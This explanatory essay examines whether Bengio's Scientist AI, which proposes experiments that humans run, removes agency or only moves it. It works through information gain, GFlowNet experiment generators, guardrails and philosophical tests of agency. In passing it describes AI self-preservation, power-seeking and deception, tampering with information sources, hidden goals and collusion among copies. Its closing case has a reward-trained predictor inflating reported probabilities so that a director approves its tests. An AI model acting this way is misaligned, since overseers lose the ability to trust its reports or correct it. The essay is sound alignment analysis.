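# Does having humans run the experiments remove agency from a scientist AI, or only move it?

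## The dispute and the ideas needed to follow it

Scientist AI is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence that would explain the world and answer questions about it, but would have no goals and take no actions of its own. When it needed new evidence, it would suggest an experiment for people to carry out. For example, a laboratory might want to know why a cancer drug shrinks some tumours but not others. The AI has two theories left, and to tell them apart it suggests giving the drug to cells that lack one particular gene. A technician runs the test and types in the result. The AI drops one of the theories and suggests another test.

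An agent is a system that chooses its actions because of the outcomes they would bring about. *Discovering Agents*, which defines agency in causal terms, similarly describes an agent as picking an action because it expects something desirable to follow. The AI chose the test but did none of the physical work, which the technician carried out. The laboratory's director, whose question about the drug prompted the test, may not have been in the building. Which of them, if any, is the agent? People who automate science often pass over this question. Their papers commonly call experiment-designing systems "agents", as van Lier (2023) noted in *Introducing a four-fold way to conceptualize artificial agency*, which examines the basis for that label.

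### The proposal and its motive

The proposal comes from Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and Turing Award winner. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) set it out at length in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. In their design, a world model, which represents how things cause one another, generates theories that would explain the data. An "inference machine" then answers questions by averaging over those theories, weighting each by its posterior, the probability it has after the data are taken into account. The answer is a probability, such as 0.7 that a drug works by blocking a certain protein. Fortune (2026) reported that such a system would not try to persuade, flatter or please anyone.

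The case for leaving out agency starts with what an AI would have reason to do in pursuit of even a harmless goal, such as curing a disease. It cannot cure anything once somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. More control over its surroundings, including people, would also help. If it is still weaker than the humans who might object, it does better to hide its intentions until it is stronger. Self-preservation, power-seeking and deception therefore serve almost any goal, and none of them requires malice. Bengio and colleagues add that nobody yet knows how to specify an AI's goals without loopholes, or how to ensure that training gives it the goal its developers intended.

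Existing systems provide some evidence for this. In *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Bengio said that deceptive and self-preserving behaviour becomes more common as AIs get better at reasoning and planning. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he traced this behaviour to two stages of training. AIs pick up human drives by imitating human text, and instrumental drives by being rewarded for success. He said that even a 1% chance of something very bad is too much, not that present methods are bound to fail. This evidence comes from AIs trained to imitate people and pursue goals, so it doesn't show whether a pure predictor would avoid the problem. For that, the proposal relies on its analysis of what agency is.

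### Three properties

Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree and break it into three properties.

Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and use it. Affordances are the actions open to a system and the freedom it has in choosing among them. The authors give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who can be very intelligent but have no affordances. Goal-directedness means preferring some states of the world to others and selecting outputs accordingly. The authors look for a broken symmetry, which means that the system favours one outcome over another when everything else is equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that has only learned to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, but it acquires one if its designers give one class twice the weight of another.

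They claim that an AI needs all three properties to pose the dangers described above, so removing any one should deal with most of them. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence and restricts the other two as far as possible. It is trained only to explain a fixed body of data, so training never rewards it for changing anything outside the computer. Its affordances shrink because each well-posed question has a single correct probability, given the data and the starting assumptions, which leaves the system no choice of answer. They acknowledge that in practice a neural network only approximates that probability. By their account, removing one property would have been enough, but they restrict two for redundancy.

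It is less clear that the affordances are gone. Bengio and colleagues observe that even an AI shut inside an isolated computer has some, because it can influence the people who operate it. They also grant that even a question-answering machine can be viewed as an agent that acts through its users, which they say would be worrying if the machine had goals. Much therefore depends on the AI having no goals, and critics have disputed that too. In the online discussion below Bengio and colleagues' summary of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one commenter pointed out that it is easy to train an AI that only classifies chess moves by quality, and that relabeling its outputs as "moves" turns it into a player without any change to the model.

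### Where experiments came in

The idea dates from May 2023, when Bengio published the essay *AI Scientists* on his website. It proposed AIs modelled on ideal scientists, which build theories and do not act. If such systems were useful enough, he argued, people could have the benefits of AI without first solving alignment, the problem of getting an AI's goals to match human ones. In the first version of the essay, people could ask the system to suggest experiments, but they would decide whether to act on the suggestions.

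A later revision is stricter. Bengio now models the AI on a "non-experimental" scientist, like a pure physicist who reads about everyone else's experiments and never does one. He lists "experimentalists" alongside "executives" among the systems a policy might ban unless someone proves them safe. He also distinguishes two neural networks. The AI Scientist approximates P(theory | data), the probability of each theory given the data. The AI Agent approximates P(answer | question, data), and he calls it an agent because somebody can ask it how to achieve a goal and then do what it answers.

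By 2025, the system that Bengio and colleagues call Scientist AI, and describe as non-agentic, included counterparts to both networks. It also included experiments again. The system proposes informative ones, and "Humans can then perform or simulate" them. In a talk titled *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio again described a theoretical scientist who plans no experiments, but added that the system could later be used to plan them. The role of experiment planning has therefore varied across accounts of the proposal, and critics focus on it.

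### The relocation claim

Their objection is older than Scientist AI. Around 2011 Holden Karnofsky proposed "tool AI", a system that would calculate which action best serves some purpose and display the result, whereas an agent would also execute the action. The essayist Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* with cases close to the one above, including an AI that picks out promising drug molecules while doctors run the trials. Gwern argued that people act on the output of such tools. People ask for driving directions because they intend to drive, and drivers who follow a navigation app become its "appendages", numerous enough to change the traffic the app is predicting.

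A commenter on the 2025 proposal argued that if you plan to do the experiments the model suggests, "then it's an agent". Someone replied that training decides whether a model is an agent, whatever people do with its outputs, and that nobody was proposing to train this one on the outcomes of its own experiments. A further comment suggested that the model alone might not be an agent while "the model + the way it is used" might be. This is the most defensible form of the claim that handing the experiments to humans moves agency within the whole system rather than removing it.

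The best reply in that discussion argues that powerful agents are worrying because their outputs are selected to cause certain outcomes even when people try to prevent them. Those outputs must therefore depend on how people will respond. An oracle, a machine that only answers questions, gives the answer it estimates to be true, however people will react. Acting on its answers does not give it the agent's dangerous property. The commenter set aside self-fulfilling predictions and conceded that wiring an oracle into a feedback loop with its environment could produce dangerous agency.

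That concession matters because an experiment loop (theory, choice of experiment, execution, new data, revised theory) is a feedback loop with people in the middle. Bengio and colleagues say one could turn Scientist AI into an agent in a similar way, by feeding its own outputs and the new observations back into the next query. If the experiment loop differs from this, the difference must be in the content of the queries and in what people do between them.

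### Observation and intervention

Experiments matter to this dispute because changing the world yields different information from watching it. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and your neighbour carries an umbrella on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. If you see her with an umbrella, the chance of rain rises to about 79% (0.27 out of 0.34). If you instead hand her an umbrella every morning, whatever the forecast, the chance of rain is still 30%. Handing her the umbrella is an intervention, which means you set a variable from outside instead of observing it, and is written do(X=x). In symbols, P(rain | umbrella) is about 0.79 and P(rain | do(umbrella)) is 0.30.

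The drug laboratory has the same problem. If patients who took the drug recovered more often, the drug may have helped them, or their doctors may have prescribed it mainly to patients with milder cases. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critical post, says two things can be correlated because the first causes the second, the second causes the first, both have a common cause, or the way the cases were selected produced the pattern. It concludes that nobody can deduce the correct causal model without causal assumptions or actions, and that an AI confined to conditional probabilities will therefore fall short.

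Bengio accepts a large part of this. He writes in the revised essay that even an infinite dataset is consistent with many causal theories unless it includes experiments on every causal variable, and that we cannot do some of those experiments, since we cannot move the sun. But the critic's conclusion depends on the condition "without causal assumptions". A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally come before their effects and that people are usually right when they talk about causes. The post's author answered that a system relying on these would be indexing human knowledge and would not be a scientist. Neither of them discussed the case of the drug laboratory, where a technician makes the intervention and the AI learns from the record of it.

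### Five roles

To say who is doing what in such a case, it helps to divide the work of an experiment into five roles.

| Role | In the drug laboratory | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the question | Asking why the drug fails on some tumours | The director |
| Selecting the experiment | Picking the test on cells that lack the gene | The AI |
| Approving it | Letting the test go ahead | Nobody in particular; the technician, by going ahead |
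| Executing it | Treating the cells and recording what happens | The technician |
| Learning from the result | Revising the probabilities of the theories | The AI |

The AI's role differs between proposals. In Bengio's revised essay, it only learns. In the 2025 design, it also selects experiments and does some of the approving, since Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to screen out dangerous or unethical experiments before anyone runs them. Humans carry out the experiments in both proposals, but this may involve very little choice. A technician can intervene in the world, in the full sense of do(X=x), by following a protocol without deciding anything about it. Whoever selected the experiment has decided a great deal, even without intervening. Knowing that humans run the experiments therefore doesn't settle who is choosing actions for the sake of their outcomes.

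### Three questions

The relocation claim runs together three questions, and the answers need not agree.

1. Does learning a world model need an agent somewhere? Bengio and colleagues hold that generating hypotheses and designing good experiments does not require human-like agency. Their critics make two different claims in reply, and it is easy to slide from one to the other. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* says that understanding the world is impossible without actions or causal assumptions. Gwern says that agents learn better because they can choose their own data, which is a claim about efficiency. And even if somebody has to act, it is a further step to say that the learner must.

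2. Is the human-AI pair goal-directed as a whole? Here the thing to examine is the laboratory, with its director, technician and AI together. One can ask whether it would run different tests if it knew that the world worked differently, and whether it prefers some outcomes to others. If it does, the preference might be the director's wish to treat cancer, or it might be no more than a preference for tests that reduce uncertainty, built into the way the AI selects them.

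3. If people hold the agency, is the arrangement as safe as a non-agentic AI is said to be? The safety case for Scientist AI rests on there being nothing in the machine that wants to survive, deceive or gain power. People do want things, and Bengio and colleagues say plainly that preventing misuse will take security measures and law as well as technical guardrails. People also get careless. Gwern argues that the more users trust a tool, the less they check its answers before acting on them. On the other hand, a person can refuse to run a test, and human goals are at least a familiar kind of danger. The pair could be goal-directed and still much safer than an autonomous AI, if the goals really are the humans' own and the humans can still say no.

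## The experiment cycle proposed for Scientist AI

In the 2025 design by Bengio and colleagues, the cycle of theory, experiment and new data includes two components that act before people do. An experiment generator proposes tests whose results should help distinguish between the competing theories, and a guardrail screens out proposals that look dangerous or unethical. People then perform or simulate the remaining experiments, so they can refuse only experiments that have already been proposed and screened.

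The cycle is meant to show that even experimental research doesn't need reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding it for the results of its actions. In *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2023), Jain, Deleu and colleagues, including Bengio, had already described most of the methods the cycle uses.

### Keeping several theories in play

A theory's posterior probability depends on how well it predicts the data and how simple it is. Bengio and colleagues measure simplicity by length, so each extra bit needed to state a theory halves its starting probability. If two theories fit the data equally well but one takes three more bits to state, the longer one ends up one-eighth as likely as the other.

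The AI still keeps the less likely theory. Jain and colleagues point out that many standard methods pick a direction arbitrarily when observation can't show which of two variables causes the other. An AI that did this would have no uncertainty left for an experiment to reduce.

Nobody can list every possible theory of a real disease, so a neural network samples theories one at a time. One existing program builds causal diagrams by adding an arrow at each step. Its probabilities come close to the exact ones on problems small enough to calculate exactly. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have tried such methods only on short theories in particular domains and have yet to show that the methods scale.

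### What an experiment is worth

To compare experiments, the generator uses information gain, the expected drop in uncertainty about which theory is true. The measure of uncertainty is entropy. If a result can turn out in several ways, you take each probability p, work out −p log₂ p, and add these up. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has only 0.469 bits, because you can usually guess how it will land. For any experiment,

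information gain = H(result) − average of H(result | theory)

where H stands for entropy. The first term is the entropy of the AI's overall prediction, which averages over all its theories. The second is the entropy that remains once you assume a particular theory is true, averaged over the theories according to their posteriors. Subtracting it removes plain noise. An experiment that amounts to tossing a fair coin has a very uncertain result, but the result is just as uncertain under every theory, so the gain is zero. The best experiments are those where each theory makes a firm prediction and the predictions disagree.

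Suppose X and Y are two coins. Each lands heads (written 1) half the time, but they agree on 90% of throws. In one theory, X causes Y, and in the other, Y causes X. The AI gives each theory a probability of 0.5.

Watching more throws doesn't help, because both theories predict two heads 45% of the time, two tails 45%, and each kind of mismatch 5%. After a million throws, the posterior is still 0.5 and the information gain is 0 bits.

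Now someone holds X at heads, an intervention written do(X=1), and watches Y. If X causes Y, then Y lands heads with probability 0.9. If Y causes X, the intervention doesn't affect Y, which lands heads with probability 0.5. The AI's overall prediction is therefore 0.7, with an entropy of 0.8813 bits. The entropy is 0.4690 bits under the first theory and 1 bit under the second, for an average of 0.7345 bits. The information gain is the overall entropy minus this average, about 0.147 bits.

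If Y lands heads, the probability that X causes Y rises to 0.643 (0.45 out of 0.70). Tails is stronger evidence and lowers it to 0.167 (0.05 out of 0.30). One throw leaves the AI uncertain, but if X does cause Y, about a dozen would typically make it 99% confident.

The AI can't choose a test to favour one theory, at least if its probabilities are right. Heads comes up 70% of the time and tails 30%, and with those weights the two posteriors average 0.5, where the AI started. The same holds for any other experiment. A high score means the test is likely to settle which theory is right, whatever the result.

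### Training the estimator and the generator

With two coins and two theories, anyone can do this sum by hand. With a real laboratory's theories and possible results there are far too many terms, so Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to estimate the answer. Each training example takes three steps:

1. An exploratory version of the experiment generator proposes an experiment, such as do(X=1).
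2. The AI samples a relevant theory according to its posterior.
3. The AI samples a result, assuming that this theory is true and that someone has performed the experiment.

The AI then compares the probability of that result under the sampled theory with its average probability under all the theories. The estimator learns to predict the logarithm of their ratio. For do(X=1), there are four cases.

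| Sampled theory | Sampled result | How often | Target, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | Y=1 | 45% | +0.363 |
| X causes Y | Y=0 | 5% | −1.585 |
| Y causes X | Y=1 | 25% | −0.485 |
| Y causes X | Y=0 | 25% | +0.737 |

The weighted average of the targets is 0.147, the information gain worked out above, though no single target is the right answer. Jain and colleagues train the estimator by penalising its squared error, which is lowest on average when the estimator guesses the mean of the targets. The estimator generally needs only one theory and one result for each experiment, because it can apply what it learns from similar experiments.

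The estimator is trained only on synthetic results, not real coin throws, so it learns what the AI's current theories imply about an experiment. Real results can affect the estimator only by changing those theories.

The generator is a GFlowNet (generative flow network). It builds the description of an experiment piece by piece, much as the published versions build a molecule from fragments. In the drug laboratory, it might first pick a cell type, then a gene to remove, then a dose. Jain and colleagues describe this in reinforcement learning terms ("policy", "action", "reward"), but each action only adds a piece to a description inside the computer.

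A GFlowNet samples options with probability proportional to their scores. Suppose the score is information gain, and three experiments would yield 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 bits. A system that maximised information gain would always propose the first, whereas a GFlowNet would propose them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. To get these proportions right, the network needs the total of all the scores. Nobody can add up the scores of every possible experiment, so the network learns an estimate of the total during training.

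A generator that samples experiments favours the top-scoring one less strongly than a maximiser does, but its designers can adjust how much less. Bengio and colleagues require only that more informative experiments be more probable, and they mention that changing a GFlowNet's "temperature" can turn it into an approximate optimiser. If the designers raised each of the three scores to the tenth power before sampling, the first experiment would be chosen 99.9% of the time. Bengio and colleagues also list a related worry, that an AI asked for action plans might mimic reward maximisation just by sampling the most probable ones.

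The argument for variety is that scores are imperfect. In one test, researchers had GFlowNets design molecules to bind to a protein involved in some heart and respiratory diseases, using a neural network's estimate of how well each would bind. Jain and colleagues report that the GFlowNets found many more distinct kinds of high-scoring molecule than the rival methods, though not always the best one. The test was a computer simulation, and the GFlowNets designed molecules rather than experiments.

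The coins show why variety could matter for experiments too. Suppose that neither coin affects the other and a hidden magnet moves both, but the AI hasn't thought of magnets. If it only asks people to hold X, Y will land heads half the time, and the AI will become almost certain that Y causes X. If it sometimes asks them to hold Y instead, X will also land heads half the time, which suggests that X causes Y. Neither theory can then explain all the results, which at least shows that something is missing. Information gain couldn't have revealed the problem in advance, because it measures disagreement only among the theories the AI already has. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the AI every theory that human scientists have proposed, which would cover magnets but not causes that nobody has thought of.

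### Screening out dangerous experiments

An experiment can be informative and still be too dangerous to run. Suppose an AI gives equal probability to two theories about a new compound. One predicts that a certain dose is harmless to people, and the other that it is always fatal. Giving the dose to a patient would settle the question, for a gain of 1 bit, but has a 50% chance of killing the patient. A test on human cells might be almost as informative, but nothing in the formula makes the AI prefer it.

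Jain and colleagues note that the decision to run an experiment may depend on its risks and costs as well as the information it would provide, and they suggest dividing the information gain by the cost. Bengio and colleagues add a guardrail, which would be the Scientist AI itself, possibly as a separate copy. It considers the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, such as a rule against harm, and estimates the probability that the experiment would break the rule under at least one of them. If that probability is above a threshold, it blocks the experiment. In Bengio's revised essay, people choose the threshold.

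This works well in the patient's case. The AI is uncertain which theory is right, so the guardrail estimates a 50% risk where a more confident system might have estimated none. But the guardrail relies on theories that may be the same ones the generator used. If the compound is dangerous for a reason that none of them includes, neither the guardrail nor the generator will detect the danger.

### What is left for people to choose

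Of the five roles, running the experiment clearly belongs to people. Even this role can be very small, since Bengio and colleagues allow the experiments to be simulated. A person might then only start a program whose results would depend on what its programmers already knew about the world.

The AI selects the experiment. The designers choose the kind of score, and the AI calculates the scores of particular experiments and samples from them accordingly. If training were perfect, there would be one correct score for each experiment and one correct set of sampling probabilities, so the AI would not decide what counts as informative. It would still select experiments for their predicted results, just as a chess program that always finds the best move selects moves for their predicted results without deciding what counts as winning. Jain and colleagues similarly describe the standard theory of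 experiment design as modelling a "rational agent" that maximises expected utility. This does not settle whether the whole cycle is an agent.

The AI also learns from the result, though what it learns depends on people performing the experiment as specified and recording it correctly. The AI keeps no memory between queries, so the accumulated data connect one round to the next. These data are records of experiments, which people can read, and they needn't include any plan.

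The guardrail reviews each experiment first and can refer difficult cases to people. In the cycle Bengio and colleagues describe, an ordinary experiment that passes this review needs no human approval, although whoever is supposed to perform it could refuse.

People probably have the most influence when they set the question. Information gain is always about something in particular, which somebody has to choose. In the simplest case Jain and colleagues consider, it is the causal model behind the results, and the AI pursues knowledge for its own sake. For drug discovery, they would instead ask which molecules bind well to a protein, have low toxicity and are cheap to make. An experiment that reveals a lot about how cells work might then score close to zero, because it doesn't help identify those molecules. The formula is the same, but the AI now selects experiments that serve somebody's wish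 for a cheap and safe drug.

The director has more choice when the generator lists more experiments. Suppose a laboratory could run a million different tests. Narrowing a million options to one takes about 20 yes-or-no decisions. If the generator lists 16 tests and the director picks one, the director has made 4 of those decisions and the AI has made the other 16. The director can ask for a longer list. But Bengio and colleagues propose a generator because nobody can go through all the possible experiments, and for the same reason nobody can check that the AI hasn't passed over a better one.

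This arithmetic understates the value of a refusal, which can prevent a disaster even though it barely narrows the options. It also leaves out the benefit of sampling, which gives the director a list of different ideas, whereas a maximiser might offer 16 versions of the same one. The director therefore has a real choice, but mostly among the AI's suggestions, and makes it using the AI's estimate of what could be learned from each.

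### Tampering with the source of information

Bengio and colleagues also warn that an AI allowed to design experiments in the real world might, in trying to reduce uncertainty, tamper with the sources of its information gain. They don't give an example, but the formula suggests which kinds of tampering would score well.

The crudest kinds of sensor tampering wouldn't increase an experiment's expected information gain. If the AI proposed rigging a sensor to always read "heads", the gain would be zero because every theory would predict the same reading. A sensor that produced random numbers would also yield zero gain, since its output would be equally unpredictable under every theory. This protection depends on the AI modelling the rigged sensor correctly, and a flawed estimator could still give a useless experiment a high score.

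Cases are harder when an experiment would yield real information by unacceptable means. Breaking into a hospital's records might reveal a great deal about a drug. So might a trial that patients couldn't withdraw from, because data is lost when patients leave. Planning further ahead would make the problem worse. The basic method scores one experiment at a time, but Jain and colleagues mention that an AI could also plan whole sequences of experiments, which takes more computation. Such planning would favour anything that kept later experiments possible, including the AI's own access to the laboratory. Bengio and colleagues see a similar danger in an AI that maximises the long-term accuracy of its predictions, since it could improve its accuracy by making the world more predictable.

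To prevent such plans, the designers exclude hacking from the experiment's scope and treat the AI's own computations as outside the world in which it imagines its experiments. A plan to alter the AI's code would then change no predicted result and yield no information gain, so there would be no reason for the generator to propose it.

Ruling out tampering requires someone to define it. Every experiment interferes with something in order to learn from it, and recalibrating a microscope changes a source of information just as breaking one does. Whether reading a patient's file is legitimate depends on consent, even though the data are the same either way. Placing the AI's code outside the modelled world protects the code but not the hospital's records, which are still inside it. To rule out breaking into those records as well, the designers need a rule about permission, and the AI has to interpret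 it correctly in cases they didn't foresee.

The remedy also assumes that the modelled world resembles the real one in everything that affects the experiment. But the AI's computer is part of the real laboratory, and the people there read the AI's suggestions. If an experiment would accidentally damage that computer, an AI that leaves the computer out of its model won't aim for the damage, but it won't foresee it either. The guardrail therefore needs a more complete model of the world than the generator does. Bengio and colleagues propose something like this when they suggest that a second copy of the AI should assess what would happen if people saw the first copy's answer.

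Assuming that the AI never existed also creates a consistency problem. The paper warns that if a hypothetical scenario contradicts the training data, the probabilities become undefined and any answer will satisfy the training objective. After a hundred rounds, the data will include the results of a hundred experiments that the AI suggested, which is hard to reconcile with that assumption. A narrower assumption avoids most of this problem. The AI can accept the past as it was and predict only what would follow if somebody now set X to 1. The notation do(X=1) doesn't specify who sets X or who suggested it, so the query needn't mention the AI.

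The most important assumption is that the AI answers for the hypothetical world described in the query. A predictor with no goals will do so because that is what it was asked. If the network had somehow acquired a goal, telling it to imagine itself disconnected wouldn't remove the goal. In the comments on the post by Bengio and colleagues, one critic objected that this kind of hypothetical query "basically breaks down in the face of collusion". One copy's answer may assume that nobody will read it, but people do read the answers, and several copies with a shared goal could exploit that.

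Bengio and colleagues give two reasons to think that hidden goals are unlikely, though they say the threat needs more research. First, a theory that includes a hidden goal takes longer to write down, and a theory 10 bits longer starts out 1,024 times less probable. Second, scheming uses computation that the network needs for accurate predictions. The first reason applies most directly to the theories the AI generates, but a goal could instead lie in the trained network that generates them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) relies more on how training treats new data. These data enter only a later training run, so the current run never rewards an attempt to manipulate them.

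## A laboratory considered as one agent

Suppose the cancer laboratory uses Scientist AI in the simplest way. Its director wants a cure and asks which of several tests is most likely to bring one closer. The Predictor, the trained part of Scientist AI, returns a probability for each test. A short, ordinary program called the scaffold ranks the tests by probability. The director usually approves the top test, technicians run it, and the result joins the data for the next round.

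The director is obviously an agent, and the Predictor isn't one if it works as its designers intend. It is less obvious whether the laboratory as a whole is an agent, and whether that would make the AI inside it more dangerous.

### Would it act differently in a different world?

In *Discovering Agents*, Zachary Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm is an agent because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers cared less about price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

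In the paper's worked example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends only 75% of the time and otherwise slips the opposite way. Some cheese is in the right-hand square with 90% probability and in the left-hand one with 10%. If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), against 30% if it heads left. Left would become the better choice if either the cheese odds were swapped or the ice were so bad that the mouse usually slipped the wrong way. A mouse that learns of either change and switches direction is an agent.

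The same method separates means from ends. If the mouse's chance of getting cheese no longer depended on where it stood, the mouse would stop responding to the state of the ice, because its position mattered only as a way of getting the cheese.

The laboratory passes this test easily. If its members learned that the tumours depended on a different gene, they would test different cells. We can also identify the laboratory's goal by asking what it would do if another group's vaccine were about to wipe out the disease. It would drop the project if it wanted a cure, but carry on if it wanted to understand the tumours.

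But a system can pass the test because of something that happened long before. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still turn the heater on whenever the room is cold, so by itself it isn't an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. For the same reason, *Discovering Agents* counts reinforcement learning as an agent while it is training a system, but generally doesn't count the finished system, because its policy no longer changes.

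The Predictor on its own is a trickier case because its probabilities change with the evidence, which might look like adaptation. One can check by asking whether its outputs would still change with the evidence if they affected nothing. A mouse whose movements affected nothing would have no reason to prefer one direction, so news about the cheese would no longer change its choice. But a Predictor whose answers nobody read would still raise its estimate for the gene test when the evidence for it grew stronger, because it responds to the evidence and not to the effects of its answers.

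During training, the scientist AI's answers affect the score that the developers use to adjust it. By the reasoning applied to reinforcement learning, this makes the training process an agent that pursues a good score. This is fairly harmless if the score depends only on a fixed body of data, because nothing that happens in the laboratory can improve the score.

An accurate predictor can be part of an agent. *Discovering Agents* describes a common reinforcement learning design with two parts, a critic and an actor. The critic predicts how much reward each available action would bring, and the actor takes the action with the highest prediction. Developers score the critic only on accuracy. If it predicts a reward of 5 and the actor receives 3, the penalty is 4, the square of the difference. The actor only follows the critic's predictions and doesn't respond directly to changes in how the world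 works. Yet together they pursue reward. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had pointed out that a plausible diagram of this design, in which only the critic is an agent, implies that the system isn't trying to influence the world. *Discovering Agents* agrees that this conclusion is wrong, and shows that the incentive to influence the world reappears when the diagram treats the two parts as a single agent.

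The laboratory works much like an actor-critic system, with the Predictor as the critic and the habit of running the top-ranked test as the actor. The authors count the critic as an agent because it would make different predictions if developers scored them differently. The Predictor's training process is an agent in the same limited sense. But the actor follows the critic's predictions, so those predictions also affect the rewards they are scored against. In principle, the critic could score better by steering the actor towards rewards that are easy to predict. Bengio and colleagues try to prevent this by training the Predictor on fixed data, which its predictions can't affect. The Predictor then gains nothing by steering the laboratory, but the Predictor and the testing habit together can still pursue a cure.

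Two weaknesses of the method limit what we can conclude from this verdict. When the authors tried it on a human and a robot helper who share a single goal, it merged them into one agent. They call this a mistake and hope to correct it. Treating the director and her AI as one agent may therefore mean only that their aims coincide. The answer also depends on what the diagram includes. If it leaves out the director's choice of question, the method may label the selection of experiments as the decision, because that is the next thing her choice affects. A diagram of only the AI and its list will therefore show more agency there than one that includes the director.

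### Predicting the laboratory from its aims

We can also ask how an outsider would best predict what the laboratory will do. In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Dennett (1971) considered someone playing against a chess computer. The player could try to work out the computer's next move from its circuits or its program, but both methods are hopeless if the computer is good enough. It is more practical to assume that the computer has the goal of winning and knows where the pieces are, and then look for the most rational move. Dennett called this the intentional stance. In his view, a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone's strategy for explaining and predicting its behavior.

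Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, argued that this doesn't make agency a matter of taste. We are free to adopt the stance or not, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact. He considers a lectern that supposedly wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world and believes it is already there. The lectern does stay put, but we knew it would, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit. The stance has to give us predictions we couldn't easily have made without it.

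The intentional stance helps predict what the laboratory will do. A rival who assumes that the laboratory wants a cure, and knows its latest data, can predict that a failed test on one gene will lead to a test on another. The rival needn't know who approves the tests or how the software works. Dennett makes a similar point about a stockbroker who orders 500 shares in General Motors. The broker could place the order through countless different movements of hand and voice without changing its effect on the market, and an observer who tracked every particle but didn't notice this would miss a real pattern. The laboratory's pattern would also continue if its staff or ordering system changed. The stance is less useful for the Predictor alone, because assuming that it wants to be accurate adds no predictions to those we can make from knowing that it is accurate.

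Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. They describe a system both as a "device", which follows a rule linking what it senses to what it does, and as an "agent", which has a goal and mostly takes the best available step towards it. They give the two descriptions equal probability at the start and then ask which better predicts the observed behaviour.

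The test system was a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles, the device description was far more probable. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description was more than 900 times as probable. The agent description was still more probable when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon by a route that needed only 36. A triangle that followed the walls was classified as a device, although one could have said that it wanted to avoid them.

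In one trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device description did better if the calculation assumed a single fixed goal, but the agent description did much better if the goal could change. An observer who assumed a fixed goal could likewise mistake a laboratory for a device if its director changed her mind halfway through the year.

This is a long way from a test one could run on a real laboratory. Orseau and colleagues tried their method only in small grid worlds, as *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether this kind of method can separate agents from non-agents even in principle, since a system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways. *Discovering Agents* objects that the calculation uses only a system's actual behaviour, so it could mistake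 the rock in the pipe for an agent. That objection is serious for the laboratory because an AI that reports its honest estimates could behave for months exactly like one that reports whatever will get its favourite test approved.

### Group agents

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have argued that organisations such as companies, governments and universities can be agents. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) gives their three conditions. An agent must have states that represent the world (beliefs), states that motivate it (desires or preferences), and the ability to process both and act on them.

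The data and the Predictor's probabilities serve as the laboratory's beliefs about the world, though perhaps no single staff member holds all of them. The wish for a cure motivates the laboratory, and it acts on its beliefs and this wish through its routine of approving and running tests. So the laboratory counts as an agent, and the AI supplies most of its beliefs but none of its desires.

Pettit thinks it is redundant to call a group an agent when its members simply authorise someone to decide for everyone, because we could say the same things about the individuals. This laboratory is close to being such a group. "The laboratory wants a cure" means little more than that the director wants one and the staff do as she asks. It would mean more if a committee set the aims, or if a charter kept the laboratory looking for a cure after she left.

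In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List compares organisations to AI systems as non-human agents with goals, and asks whether humans are always responsible for what such agents do. This comparison doesn't imply that an AI takes on the goals of an organisation it joins, since a person can work for a company without adopting its goals.

On all of these accounts, the laboratory can count as an agent. So could a cancer laboratory in 1950, with no AI. Its members adapted to what they learned, rivals could predict their actions from their aims, and they had shared beliefs and a shared purpose. This weakens the relocation claim as an objection to Scientist AI, because the laboratory's agency was there before the AI and needn't have moved from it. Finding out whether the AI has added any agency of its own requires examining the laboratory's parts.

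### Changing one part at a time

Dennett pointed out that a simple thermostat could just as well control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. Its internal states concern the temperature of a room only because somebody has connected it to a thermometer and a boiler. He thought such swaps would become harder as a device gained more senses and more ways to act. The Predictor is an odd case because it may contain an enormous amount of information about tumours and still be used as easily for one director's purposes as for another's.

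This suggests a test in which we replace one part of the laboratory, keep the others the same, and see whether the experiments change. Suppose the director asks how likely each experiment is to bring a cure closer, and the Predictor gives probabilities of 0.30 for the gene test, 0.20 for a new dose and 0.05 for an old antibiotic.

A new director whose goal is a profitable patent will ask the Predictor a different question, and the laboratory will run different experiments. The Predictor hasn't changed, so it will still give the gene test 0.30 if someone asks the old question again.

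In the next case, the original director returns, but developers train the Predictor by rewarding it when the laboratory gets closer to a cure, not when its predictions are accurate. It may still put the gene test first. But if the director refuses any test with a reported probability below 0.5, this Predictor has a reason to report 0.6 even if its estimate is lower. As long as she would approve the tests without persuasion, its list may be identical to the honest Predictor's, so she couldn't tell the two apart from her records.

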